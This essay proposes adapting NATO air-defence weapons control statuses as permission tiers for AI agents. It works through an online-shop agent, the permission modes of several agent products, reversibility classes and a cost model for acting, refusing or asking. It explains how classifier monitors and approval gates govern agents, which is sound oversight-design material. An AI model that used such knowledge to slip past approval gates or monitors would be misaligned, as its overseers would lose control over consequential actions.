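# NATO weapons control statuses as a model for graded permissions for AI agents

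## What the three weapons control statuses are and how they are used

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, rather than only producing text. Companies give agents access to customer databases, payment systems and running servers, where they will eventually face cases that their instructions neither allow nor forbid. A standing rule must then determine whether the agent acts, refrains or asks.

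Air defence forces have had standing rules for at least half a century on when a crew may fire at an aircraft it cannot identify. The crew of a missile battery may have very little time to decide. A mistaken shot can kill friendly aircrew or civilians, and waiting too long can lead to the loss of the base or city the battery protects. Commanders therefore issue a weapons control status, a standing order that sets the conditions under which air defence weapons may engage (attack) a target, for a given area, time and weapon. NATO and US forces use three such orders: weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold. Whether the same orders could serve as permission levels for AI agents depends first on what they permit, which common summaries get partly wrong.

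### What each status permits

NATO's glossary of military terms, *AAP-06(2019)* (2019), gives the shortest definitions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the doctrine for US armed services defending together against aircraft and missiles, gives a fuller American version.

| Status | NATO | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Crews may fire "at any target not positively recognized as friendly" | Least restrictive status. Units may engage "any target not positively identified as friendly" under the current rules of engagement |
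| Weapons tight | Crews may fire "only at targets recognized as hostile" | Normal status. Units may fire only on "targets identified as hostile" under the current rules of engagement |
| Weapons hold | Crews may fire only "in self-defence or in response to a formal order" | Most restrictive status. Units may fire only "in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority" |

The two versions agree in substance. The NATO version has "recognized" where the American version has "identified", and it requires a formal order without specifying who must give it. The American version also ties identification to the rules of engagement in force at the time, a condition NATO's entries omit.

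Suppose a battery has three aircraft on its radar. The crew has identified one as hostile and one as friendly but has been unable to identify the third. Under weapons free, the crew may fire on the hostile aircraft and the unidentified one. Under weapons tight, it may fire only on the hostile aircraft. Neither order allows it to fire on the friendly one. The two orders therefore differ only in whether the crew may fire on unidentified aircraft. NATO calls such aircraft "unknown", a term it reserves for objects that someone has evaluated but not identified.

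Under weapons hold, a crew may no longer fire just because it has identified an aircraft as hostile. Both definitions allow it to fire only in self-defence or on an order from above, though short accounts of the scheme often leave out the order. A battery that tracks a hostile bomber in the distance can report it, and fires if a commander with the necessary authority orders the engagement. NATO's bilingual glossary calls weapons hold *tir prescrit* in French, roughly "fire as ordered", beside *tir libre* for free and *tir restreint* for tight. Anyone who copies the scheme for civilian use needs to know about the provision for orders, because forbidding an action affects the work very differently from requiring approval for it.

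Weapons tight is the normal status, so a crew ordinarily needs a positive reason to fire, and lack of information is not such a reason. Air defenders accept that an unidentified attacker may come closer than they would like, in exchange for shooting at fewer of their own aircraft. Under weapons free, the crew instead needs a positive reason to hold fire.

NATO's glossary dates its entries for free, tight and hold to 1 July 1973, and its entry for the general term, "weapon control status", to August 2009. The practice may well be older than any of these entries, so its exact age is hard to establish.

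The American joint doctrine has a newer edition, dated 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Its exact wording is not openly available on the web because only holders of a military access card can read current joint publications there, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025. The scheme was still in use after the revision. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on protecting airfields from drones and missiles, lists weapons control status among the tools for managing an air battle, along with air defence warnings and fire control orders, which start or stop firing from moment to moment.

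### Rules that bind under every status

The rules of engagement take precedence over all three statuses. They are directives on when and how units may use force, issued by a competent military authority and binding on every mission in the operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) states that everyone, from the commander of the air component to individual aircrews, should understand the rules that apply to their mission.

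The name "weapons free" can mislead, because the rules of engagement still limit what a crew may do under that status. A fighter pilot under weapons free may have a missile that can hit a target far beyond the range of sight, but the Joint Chiefs permit the use of such missiles only if the rules of engagement allow it. Similarly, if a crew has recognised an airliner as a neutral civilian flight, the wording of weapons free alone would still allow them to fire, because nobody has positively identified the airliner as friendly. The rules of engagement, and the law of war behind them, forbid that shot. The statuses sort targets by what the crew knows about their identity, which is only part of what determines whether the crew may fire.

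Self-defence also applies under all three statuses. NATO's glossary mentions it only in the entry for hold, which could suggest that it lapses under free and tight. The Joint Chiefs add a note to those two statuses saying that a unit under direct threat from a missile may normally engage it, whether the missile comes from a friend or an enemy. The U.S. Air Force describes the right of self-defence as inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, but adds that it may not extend to the defence of others.

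### Several statuses at once

A status applies to particular weapons in a particular area for a particular time, so one force can work under several statuses at once. Statuses cover both fighters and surface weapons, including small arms that soldiers might use against a low-flying aircraft. They can also vary with the threat. For example, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow one status for ballistic missiles and another for "air-breathing" threats, meaning aircraft and missiles whose engines draw in air.

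A single weapons control order for everything in the air would be wrong for at least one type of threat, because the danger of waiting and the chance of error differ between missiles and manned aircraft. A ballistic missile has a distinctive flight profile, may carry a devastating warhead and leaves defenders very little time. The Joint Chiefs say the rules of engagement should normally allow an immediate response to it, and to cruise missiles as well. Manned aircraft are harder to judge because friendly ones share the sky with hostile ones, and a few more minutes of observation may show which is which.

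Commanders may also vary the status by location, establishing a weapons free zone around key government infrastructure while keeping the airspace elsewhere under weapons tight or weapons hold. An unidentified aircraft inside the zone could be fired on when the same aircraft a short distance away would not be. The evidence about its identity, including its radar signature, is the same in both places, but inside the zone the defenders stand to lose more if it is hostile, and an innocent pilot is perhaps less likely to be there.

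### Who sets a status, and how far down the authority goes

The area air defence commander sets the weapons control status for the joint force. The joint force commander, who leads all the services taking part in an operation, appoints this officer to plan and run the defence against aircraft and missiles, and typically chooses the officer who already commands the air component. The area air defence commander can delegate the power to set the status to regional or sector commanders and then, if necessary, to the tactical level. The status may reach units in a written plan or order. US forces generally pass it on by voice or text chat, not over the tactical data links that connect their systems.

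Under the U.S. Army's (2020) field manual on air and missile defence, the officer in charge of a weapon is often not the one who decides on what terms it may be used, a division of power with no obvious counterpart in an ordinary company. Army officers command the Army's missile batteries, which includes training the crews, supplying them and answering for their discipline, while the area air defence commander, who usually belongs to another service, controls when the batteries fire. Commanders can delegate authority, but they remain accountable for how their subordinates use it.

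Engagement authority, the power to decide on a particular attack, is separate from weapons control status, which describes which targets are open to attack. Engagement authority can be held at different levels of command for different targets. In an example from the Joint Chiefs, the lowest-level short-range units decide whether to attack cruise missiles and drones, missile batteries decide about ballistic missiles, and decisions about enemy aircraft normally stay with the sector commander or higher.

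Batteries usually engage aircraft under centralised control, which requires them to request permission from a higher echelon for every track (an object followed on radar). A battery under weapons tight may therefore have correctly identified an aircraft as hostile and still have to ask before it fires. Under decentralised control, the higher echelon monitors the battery and intervenes only when necessary, such as to stop two batteries from firing at the same target or to protect a friendly aircraft. The status can be the same under both arrangements, so knowing that a unit is at weapons tight is not enough to tell how much it may do without asking.

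The Joint Chiefs of Staff set conditions for delegating engagement authority. The area air defence commander must specify the limits within which others may exercise it. A control post should keep the authority as long as it can manage the battle adequately. When authority moves temporarily from one post to another, both posts and their subordinates should acknowledge the transfer. As an air battle intensifies, though, the U.S. Army envisages delegating authority as far down as the leader of a team with an Avenger, a short-range air defence system. Delegation allows faster engagement but raises the risk of hitting friendly aircraft.

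If a battery loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes over full responsibility for engaging hostile targets, but must still follow any earlier directives and the rules of engagement and weapons control status already in force. A battery under weapons hold can then fire only in self-defence or under orders it has already received, because no new order can reach it.

### Why a warning is not a permission

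Air defence warnings use a separate scale of colours to indicate how likely an attack is, not what units are permitted to do. White means that an attack by aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The area air defence commander sets the baseline warning for the joint force. Regional and sector commanders may issue a higher warning for their own areas, but not a lower one.

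The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a change of warning colour "should not automatically prescribe a specific action". Commanders might consider raising the readiness of weapons, moving units, launching aircraft that are waiting on alert, or changing the weapons control status. They might also leave the status unchanged. At an airfield under warning red, the defenders' own fighters may be returning short of fuel through the same airspace as the attackers, which would be a strong reason to stay at weapons tight. Conversely, a weapons free zone around a government building could remain in force on a day when nobody expects an attack.

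It makes sense to keep the colour and the status separate, because the colour is an estimate of what the enemy is about to do, while the status is a choice about which errors the defenders would rather risk. The estimate can be wrong, and somebody has to make the choice and answer for it. If a red warning automatically changed the status to weapons free, an enemy who could provoke a false alarm could also loosen the defenders' rules for firing when their information about what was in the air was least reliable.

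### From air defence to an online shop

Weapons control statuses already apply to some machinery that can act without a human decision on each shot. The Joint Chiefs note that certain surface-to-air systems can detect and engage targets automatically when events move very fast and targets are numerous, and they place surface-to-air systems in general under the rules of engagement and the weapons control status. An AI system that interprets an assignment and chooses its own steps is still quite different. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* covers a US handbook on countering small drones, published in July 2026 by Joint Interagency Task Force 401. According to the article, the task force describes AI as a tool for sorting and correlating sensor data and flagging anomalies, not for deciding what to engage. The task force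 makes the acceptable degree of autonomy depend on the rules of engagement, the risk to civilians and legal accountability, and it expects more autonomy to be acceptable in combat than in protecting the homeland. Air defence therefore offers a well-developed set of orders, but they evolved for use by human crews.

A small commercial example shows what the orders would have to do for an AI agent. An online shop uses an agent to keep its website running and handle routine customer service. The agent can read the server logs, restart services (the programs that run the site), alter the customer database, issue refunds and email customers. The shop is the agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. The shop's managers and engineers give those instructions on its behalf. Customers are not principals, although the agent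 reads their messages all day and does much of its work for their benefit.

Some of what the agent does, such as reading a log, is harmless because it changes nothing. Other tasks involve consequential actions, which change something outside the agent and may be hard or impossible to undo. The shop may never recover a refund that went to the wrong person, and it can't recall an email that customers have read. It may be able to restore a deleted customer record if there is a recent backup and somebody notices the loss in time. A restart that matters little at four in the morning can interrupt hundreds of purchases during a sale.

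One night the checkout slows down and an alarm goes off. The agent searches the logs and the database and finds 40,000 customer accounts that were created within an hour and have never placed an order. A malicious program may have created them, or an engineer may have been importing the customer list of a smaller shop the company has just bought. Deleting the accounts would probably fix the slowdown, but the agent has no instructions about them.

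This case is unresolved because the available evidence doesn't show whether the deletion is permitted or forbidden, just as a radar track may not show whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. The alarm shows that something is wrong with the checkout, but not whether the accounts are real, so it can't settle the question. Similarly, a red warning doesn't determine whether a battery may fire. The agent's next step depends on what standing order, if any, someone at the shop gave before the night began.

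## Translating the three statuses into permission rules

If somebody at the shop had given the agent an order modelled on weapons free, weapons tight or weapons hold, the agent would have had a rule for the 40,000 accounts. The military wording needs adapting first, because it classifies targets and the shop has to classify actions. The military orders apply to each type of target as follows.

| Target | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
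|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | May fire | May fire | May fire only on an order |
| Unknown | May fire | May not fire | May fire only on an order |
| Friendly | May not fire | May not fire | May not fire |

A unit may fire in self-defence regardless of the table, and the rules of engagement can forbid a shot that the table allows. Neither definition of weapons hold mentions friendly aircraft, so the table is based on the assumption that no commander would knowingly order an attack on one.

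Free and tight differ only in the middle row, so the choice between them would not matter if a crew could identify everything on its radar. It matters more as identification fails more often.

### From targets to actions

A missile crew has many possible targets but only one thing to do to them. The shop's agent can do many different things, so the obvious translation replaces classes of target with classes of action. An action that the shop has listed as permitted takes the place of the hostile aircraft. An action listed as forbidden takes the place of the friendly one, and an action on neither list is the unknown. This gives three permission levels:

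- In the free tier, the agent may do anything that is not on the forbidden list.
- In the tight tier, the agent may do only what is on the permitted list, and refuses everything else.
- In the hold tier, the agent may act only when someone with the authority to do so has approved that particular action.

Computer security has long used both kinds of list, usually called denylists and allowlists. If F is the set of forbidden actions and P the set of permitted ones, the free tier allows everything outside F and the tight tier allows only what is in P. The two tiers differ only on actions in neither set, including any the shop's engineers forgot to list. An agent can take those actions in the free tier but not in the tight tier. Nobody can anticipate every action, so choosing between the tiers is largely a decision about whether an agent may do things the engineers forgot to list.

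Some prohibitions should apply in every tier, just as the rules of engagement apply under every status. The shop could include its whole forbidden list in these prohibitions, so that an approval in the hold tier can't override it. To allow a forbidden action, a manager would then have to change the list first, which is slower than approving the action but harder to do by accident. The tiers don't provide for self-defence, because it isn't obvious what an agent would be defending.

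Suppose that on the night of the slow checkout, the permitted list covers reading logs, restarting the checkout service and refunding parcels the courier has recorded as lost. The forbidden list covers emailing all customers. The agent considers five actions.

| Action | Listed as | Free tier | Tight tier | Hold tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the checkout logs | Permitted | Acts | Acts | Asks |
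| Restart the checkout service | Permitted | Acts | Acts | Asks |
| Delete the 40,000 accounts | Neither | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Refund a customer whom the checkout charged twice | Neither | Acts | Refuses | Asks |
| Email every customer an apology | Forbidden | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

None of the tiers suits all five actions. An agent in the free tier would delete accounts that may belong to real people. In the tight tier, it would leave a customer without a refund that most employees would have given without hesitating. In the hold tier, it would wake an engineer to ask for permission to read a log.

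The problem with the log comes from how the hold order was translated into a permission rule. A weapons control status governs firing, so a crew under weapons hold still watches its radar. The tiers should likewise apply only to consequential actions. Reading still needs some limits. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to recording what security teams let AI agents do, points out that a wrong read changes nothing but that broad access can expose sensitive data.

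The refund, however, shows that the hold tier is not always stricter than the tight tier. In the tight tier the agent refuses the refund, whereas in the hold tier a manager could approve it within a minute. Weapons hold is the most restrictive status because it takes the decision away from the crew. But when an agent would otherwise refuse outright, sending the decision to a person allows more requests to be approved. A shop that wants each tier to be stricter than the one before would have to let people approve exceptions in the tight tier too.

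### Permission and autonomy

Most published scales for AI agents measure how much a human takes part in the work, not what the agent may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by the role of the agent's user.

At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. At the highest level the user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

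None of these roles determines which actions the agent may take. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction between autonomy and "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it may have high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent may have many powerful tools but little autonomy because it constantly stops to ask for advice.

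The shop could combine the autonomy and permission scales in the same way. At night, the agent might work with only an observer, in the tight tier, with a permitted list of two or three items. The next morning, an engineer might collaborate with the agent to repair the checkout. The engineer could put it in the free tier for that hour, being there to take over if needed. The agent would then have less autonomy but more permission than it had overnight.

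The hold tier limits the possible combinations, because somebody has to give the approvals. An agent whose user is only an observer cannot receive approval, so in the hold tier it could take no consequential action, much like a battery under weapons hold that has lost contact with headquarters.

Weapons also vary both in who or what starts each engagement and in which targets are open to attack. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that defends ships at close range. When too many missiles are coming in, its operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Crews of the Patriot missile system can also choose between automatic and semi-automatic engagement. Switching modes changes only who or what starts the engagement. In automatic mode under weapons tight, a battery would fire without waiting for a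 person, but only at aircraft it had classed as hostile. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile under weapons free makes every decision personally and may still shoot at an unknown aircraft. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires people who use both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

Military writers usually describe human participation in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must command each use of force, a human on the loop oversees an otherwise automated process, and a human off the loop takes no part in it. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that these terms are no longer useful as systems have become more complex. They are also a poor guide to how restrictive a system is, since a person in the loop under weapons free may approve a shot that an automatic battery under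 weapons tight would never take.

Several recent frameworks for AI agents also separate what an agent can do from how independently it acts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems an agent can reach, and "autonomy" for how independently it acts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines five autonomy levels independently of permission: observing, proposing, acting after approval, acting alone within bounded authority, and delegating that authority to others. Acting after approval corresponds to the hold tier. Acting alone within bounded authority could be either the free tier or the tight tier, depending on whether the boundary specifies what the agent may not do or what it may do.

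*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead uses a single scale, the Allowed Autonomy Level. As the level rises, agents act more independently, and their actions have wider effects and are harder to reverse. One number is easier for an organisation to administer than two. But the shop's night agent, which works unattended from a short permitted list, has high independence and low impact, so it has no obvious place on the scale.

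### Settings in current products

Companies that sell or publish AI agents have had to write their own permission rules, and their documentation allows a fairly direct comparison. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programming agents. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, from September 2026, shows what Claude Code may do without asking in each of six modes, and its *Permission modes* updates this to late November. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* covers Codex as of mid-2026. ZeroClaw is software for running agents that people can instruct through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, and ZeroClaw Labs' *Autonomy Levels* describes its three levels. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework for personal agents with two tiers of tools.

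| Product and setting | What runs without asking | Nearest status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads | Hold |
| Claude Code, `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Tight, but asks where a tight order would refuse |
| Claude Code, `plan` | Reads, and commands that a second model approves | None |
| Claude Code, `auto` | Whatever a second model does not block | None; free is closest |
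| Claude Code, `dontAsk` | Reads and pre-approved tools | Tight |
| Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` | Almost everything outside the user's deny rules | Free |
| Codex, read-only, never asks | Reads | Tight, with a very short list |
| Codex, Auto preset | Reads, edits and commands in the project folder | Tight, but asks where a tight order would refuse |
| Codex, full access | Everything | None, because it has no forbidden class |
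| ZeroClaw, `readonly` | Tools without side effects | Tight, with a very short list |
| ZeroClaw, `supervised` | Low-risk tools | Tight for some actions, hold for others |
| ZeroClaw, `full` | Everything outside forbidden paths and the sandbox's limits | Free |
| SemaClaw, internal tools | Everything | Tight, with a fixed list |
| SemaClaw, external tools | Nothing | Hold |

Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode is the closest match to weapons tight. The software checks each action against the user's deny rules first, then against the permission mode and the allow rules. If the action is still unresolved, the software would ask a person in other modes, but in `dontAsk` it denies the action, according to Anthropic. The mode suits automated jobs because nobody is there to answer.

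The `bypassPermissions` mode resembles weapons free. Deny rules still block actions, as the rules of engagement do, and a few especially dangerous commands still prompt the user by default. Allow rules have no effect in this mode, which fits the free tier, where everything outside F may go ahead and a list of permitted actions adds nothing. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a mistake can't affect much. Full access in Codex goes further than any military status, since some aircraft are off limits even under weapons free, while full access removes both the approvals and the sandbox, the technical barrier that limits what the agent can touch.

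In Codex, the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, such as where it can write, and a separate approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles, for reading only, for writing in the project folder and for unrestricted access. The profiles mainly limit where the agent can act. In that respect they resemble a weapons free zone, where an aircraft's treatment depends partly on its location.

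The most common arrangement in these products, which has no name in air defence, is to permit what is known to be safe and ask about the rest. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own network rules for Codex, which allow expected destinations, block destinations the company does not want Codex to reach, and require approval for unfamiliar ones. These correspond to the friendly, hostile and unknown classes, with a hold order for the unknown class alone. At the shop, such a rule would let the agent read the logs and restart the checkout by itself, stop it from sending the mass email, and make it ask somebody about the accounts and the refund. This is better than any of the three pure tiers, provided that someone is awake and considers the question properly.

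ZeroClaw's `supervised` level is stricter with unknown commands than OpenAI's approach, which requests approval only for unfamiliar actions. ZeroClaw blocks unknown commands along with denied ones, and requires approval for medium-risk actions even when the command is on its list of allowed ones. Because these actions are familiar, a person is more likely to understand the request, but a harmless command that nobody anticipated stays blocked until somebody changes the list.

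SemaClaw sorts tools by what they can reach. Internal tools, such as those for searching the agent's memory, run without the user's consent because they can't affect other systems. Tools that reach outside the agent, including file operations and calls to other services, need consent each time by default. For the shop, this would put restarts, refunds, database changes and emails all at hold, which is safe, but approving every one would probably exhaust the user.

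Claude Code's `plan` mode relies on a kind of approval that the weapons control statuses lack. In this mode, the agent researches the task and writes a plan. When the user approves the plan, the session switches to another mode and the agent starts work. An order under weapons hold covers an engagement that the commander knows about, but approving a plan may start many actions that nobody has yet seen in detail.

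In `auto` mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews most consequential actions and blocks those it judges to go beyond the user's request or to fall into certain dangerous categories. One category is deleting a stored resource that the agent did not create in the session and that the user did not name, which would probably catch the 40,000 accounts. The result resembles weapons free with a long forbidden list, but a model has to interpret the list. If the classifier gives no verdict, the software denies the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, it generally goes back to asking the user. OpenAI offers a related option for Codex, in which a reviewing model takes the user's place for eligible requests that already need approval. The nearest thing in air defence is a commander who delegates engagement authority, but that commander delegates to people who can be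 called to account. (A model can't be disciplined for a careless approval.)

### Arguments for and against the borrowing

Nobody seems to have proposed the three weapons control statuses as permission levels for AI agents before, so the translation above is new and has no record of use. The closest published idea is a broader one from Marshall (2026), a retired US Army officer, who argues in *The Digital Battle Staff* that military staff organisation already solves the problem of coordinating many AI agents. Armed forces have taken other approaches. The US Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* gives software teams six autonomy levels, from offering advice to deploying code alone, with the level set separately for each task. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest different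 permissions for AI agents in the Brazilian military depending on whether the work is administrative, strategic, operational or tactical, and keep any effect on weapon systems under direct human control.

People who know the statuses professionally have not used them as a model for AI agent permissions, which may count against the idea. But their work has mostly been about how closely humans should supervise an agent, a question the statuses were never meant to answer.

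The scheme is attractive partly because it is short. A manager can learn the three words in a minute, and switching from one to another changes how the agent treats every unresolved case without anybody rewriting a list. By comparison, Claude Code has six modes, plus rules for allowing, denying and asking, and numerous exceptions. This flexibility is useful to a programmer, but a shop manager would struggle to predict what the agent will do.

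A stronger argument is that a status forces somebody to choose a default. The Department of War warns its teams that if they leave autonomy undefined, it becomes whatever the tool does by default, and tools change. Older versions of Claude Code normally started in Manual mode, which asks before most changes. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code normally start in `auto` mode unless somebody has chosen otherwise. Anthropic shows users a notice the first time this happens, but a team that had never chosen a mode could still go from something like weapons hold to something closer to weapons free by installing an update. In air defence, a named commander sets the status, and crews know which one is normal.

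The scheme's half-century of use is weaker evidence. It suggests that crews can remember and apply the three orders under pressure, but not that the same orders suit refunds and database changes. Software companies also arrived at rules for allowing, denying and asking, apparently without help from air defence, so the basic logic may have little to do with the military. The companies could still borrow the habit of naming the default, limiting it to an area and a time, and making one person responsible for it.

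An agent's actions, however, are far more varied than firing a missile. A battery's order needs to cover only that one act, and the uncertainty is mostly about the target. The shop's order has to cover thousands of possible acts whose effects depend on the details, so an entry like "restart the checkout" isn't specific enough if the harm depends on the hour. A free tier works only as well as its list of forbidden actions, and a complete list is hard to write even for one trade. The default rules for Claude Code's classifier contain more than forty entries, some covering particular forms of a single command, and Anthropic has added more in successive versions.

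A permitted action is also an imperfect match for a "hostile" aircraft. Defenders want to shoot down a hostile aircraft, and people may die if they don't, whereas a permitted action is usually just something the shop doesn't mind. If the agent fails to send a routine email, the customer waits until morning. Weapons free exists because air defenders have to balance two grave errors. For most of what a commercial agent does, refusing causes a delay, while acting wrongly may do much more harm. This favours the tight tier as the usual setting, and the shop should want a better reason for the free tier than a commander would need for weapons free.

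The names could also cause confusion. An engineer who sees "free tier" in a settings menu could easily take it to mean a product plan that costs nothing, which is what the phrase normally means in software.

Deleting the 40,000 accounts fits the military scheme better than most of the agent's work does, because it involves actual targets. The shop could order the agent to delete only accounts that the evidence shows to be malicious, instead of putting "delete accounts" on a list. That order would be nearly the same as the original weapons tight rule. It would leave most of the accounts alone on the first night, because nobody could yet tell which ones were malicious.

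## Assigning a status to each kind of action

No single tier suited all five actions the agent considered on the night of the slow checkout. Air defence commanders solve the same problem by declaring different statuses for different weapons, areas and periods, and the shop can do the same. Its engineers would divide the agent's work into parts, separate preparing an action from carrying it out, and assign each part the tier with the lowest average loss.

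### Dividing the work

A system, such as the payment service or the customer database, takes the place of an area, and a type of action takes the place of a weapon. Periods work the same way. The shop also needs limits on size, because a refund can be for £5 or £5,000.

One part of the work might be refunding up to £20 for double charges, and another might be restarting the checkout between two and five in the morning. The time limit makes the vague entry for restarts on the permitted list specific enough to use. For parts this narrow, the tiers reduce to letting the agent act, making it refuse or making it ask.

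*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a classifier that divides agents' actions in much this way, by how reversible they are. Each tool starts in the class that fits its broadest possible effect. Rules then lower the class for narrower uses, which the classifier recognises from the values the agent passes to the tool. If those values are missing or match no rule, the tool keeps its starting class. A tool that the classifier doesn't know goes into the most severe class.

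They advise basing each lowering rule on a narrow form known to be safe, not on the absence of an obviously dangerous word. For instance, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. The shop could likewise start all refunds at hold and then move particular kinds to the permitted list.

The engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting them by reversibility and impact, and warns that coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain. A small shop could probably keep a dozen or two categories up to date, but not several hundred.

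### Preparing and executing

US doctrine separates permission to prepare an attack from permission to carry it out. Commit authority allows a commander to send a fighter to intercept an aircraft, or to direct a battery to track and target it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commit authority "does not imply engagement authority", so the commander needs further permission before anyone fires. Committing and engaging remain separate decisions even when one unit holds both authorities. The joint force commander may pass commit authority down to sector commanders and keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a lower command doesn't escalate the conflict by accident.

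Drafting a refund and sending it would be separate permissions for the shop's agent. The agent could find the order, work out the amount and fill in the form, leaving a manager to send it. It could also prepare to delete the 40,000 accounts by listing them, comparing them with the customer list of the shop the company has just bought, saving a copy and writing the deletion command without running it. A manager who receives all this can decide much faster than one who receives only a question.

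Separating drafting from execution works only if drafting changes nothing that matters. Some payment systems might set money aside as soon as somebody drafts a refund, and a scheduled email goes out unless somebody cancels it. Engineers need to check what each tool does when the agent drafts an action. If drafting has effects outside the agent, it is a consequential action and needs its own status.

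### What the shop can undo

The harm from a mistake depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for the most severe. R1 means that somebody can restore the earlier state exactly, which requires three things:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
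- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

Deleting the 40,000 accounts could fail on all three counts. The accounts are less than a day old, so the latest backup may not include them. The agent may have permission to delete records but not to restore a backup. And if some of the accounts belong to real people, one of them may try to log in and find the account gone.

Restoring the old state can also destroy newer work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the agent added a table to a database. Removing the table made the database look as it had before, but also erased a row that somebody had added in the meantime. If the shop restored its whole database from a backup, it would likewise lose every order placed since the backup. Restoring only the deleted records from a copy would be much safer, and the agent could make that copy while preparing the deletion.

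R2 covers actions whose effects somebody can repair, except for a limited difference that the principal accepts. An action doesn't belong in R2 just because it has a "refund" or "delete" button. Deleting a public message, for example, doesn't make people forget what they read. A message deliberately sent to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can later delete it, so every email to a customer is R4.

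Irreversible actions may be fairly rare in practice. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of the 536 tools in their registry, or 21%, in R4. Both figures can be right, because agents may seldom use the most dangerous tools they have.

Both figures are uncertain. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. A customer service agent sends emails all day, so its share would be much higher. Waghmare and Sufi's labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the registry and 67 were more severe. The shop should expect its own engineers to disagree about some actions too.

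*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a "reversibility ratio" for a whole task, which engineers can work out from the task's tools before the agent starts. This would let them compare two assignments quickly. The ratio can only be approximate, though, because the same deletion is reversible only if a fresh backup exists when it happens.

Reversible actions can still do harm. Restarting a checkout service takes no more than a minute, but some of the customers it interrupts will not return. Reversibility is therefore only one factor in estimating the harm from a mistake.

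### Choosing by cost

For each part of the work, the engineers need to estimate the probability q that an action is authorised and intended, the harm H from taking it if it is not, the loss D from not taking it if it is, and the burden c of asking somebody. If that person's answer is reliable, the expected loss from each choice is simple to calculate.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | (1 − q)H |
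| Refuse | qD |
| Ask | c |

The agent should take the option with the smallest expected loss. If c is small enough for asking to be worthwhile at all, the agent acts without asking when (1 − q)H is below c, or equivalently when q is above 1 − c/H. It refuses when qD is below c, or equivalently when q is below c/D, and it asks when q is between these two thresholds. People who approve requests also make mistakes, so asking is worth less than this calculation suggests.

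The idea is older than current AI agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked if it was moderate and opened the calendar if it was high. The two thresholds came from the value of each possible outcome, such as opening the calendar for someone who didn't want it. Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly, which the shop's managers might find easier than estimating how bad each mistake would be.

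Two cases with invented figures show how much the harm matters. In the first, the checkout appears to have charged a customer £10 twice. A mistaken refund would cost the shop £10. Refusing a justified refund would cost £20, because the customer might not come back. Asking a manager would take £2 worth of time. With H = 10, D = 20 and c = 2, the agent should act when q is above 0.8, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and refuse when it is below 0.1. At q = 0.9, for example, acting costs £1 on average, asking £2 and refusing £18.

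In the second case, the agent considers deleting the 40,000 accounts, and a mistake would cost £50,000. D and c stay the same to isolate the effect of the harm. The agent should still refuse when q is below 0.1, but it may act unasked only when q is above 0.99996, which allows one mistake in 25,000 decisions. To be 95% confident of an error rate that low, the shop would need about 75,000 similar decisions in a row without a mistake. No shop will ever have such a record for mass deletions, so in practice mass deletions belong at hold.

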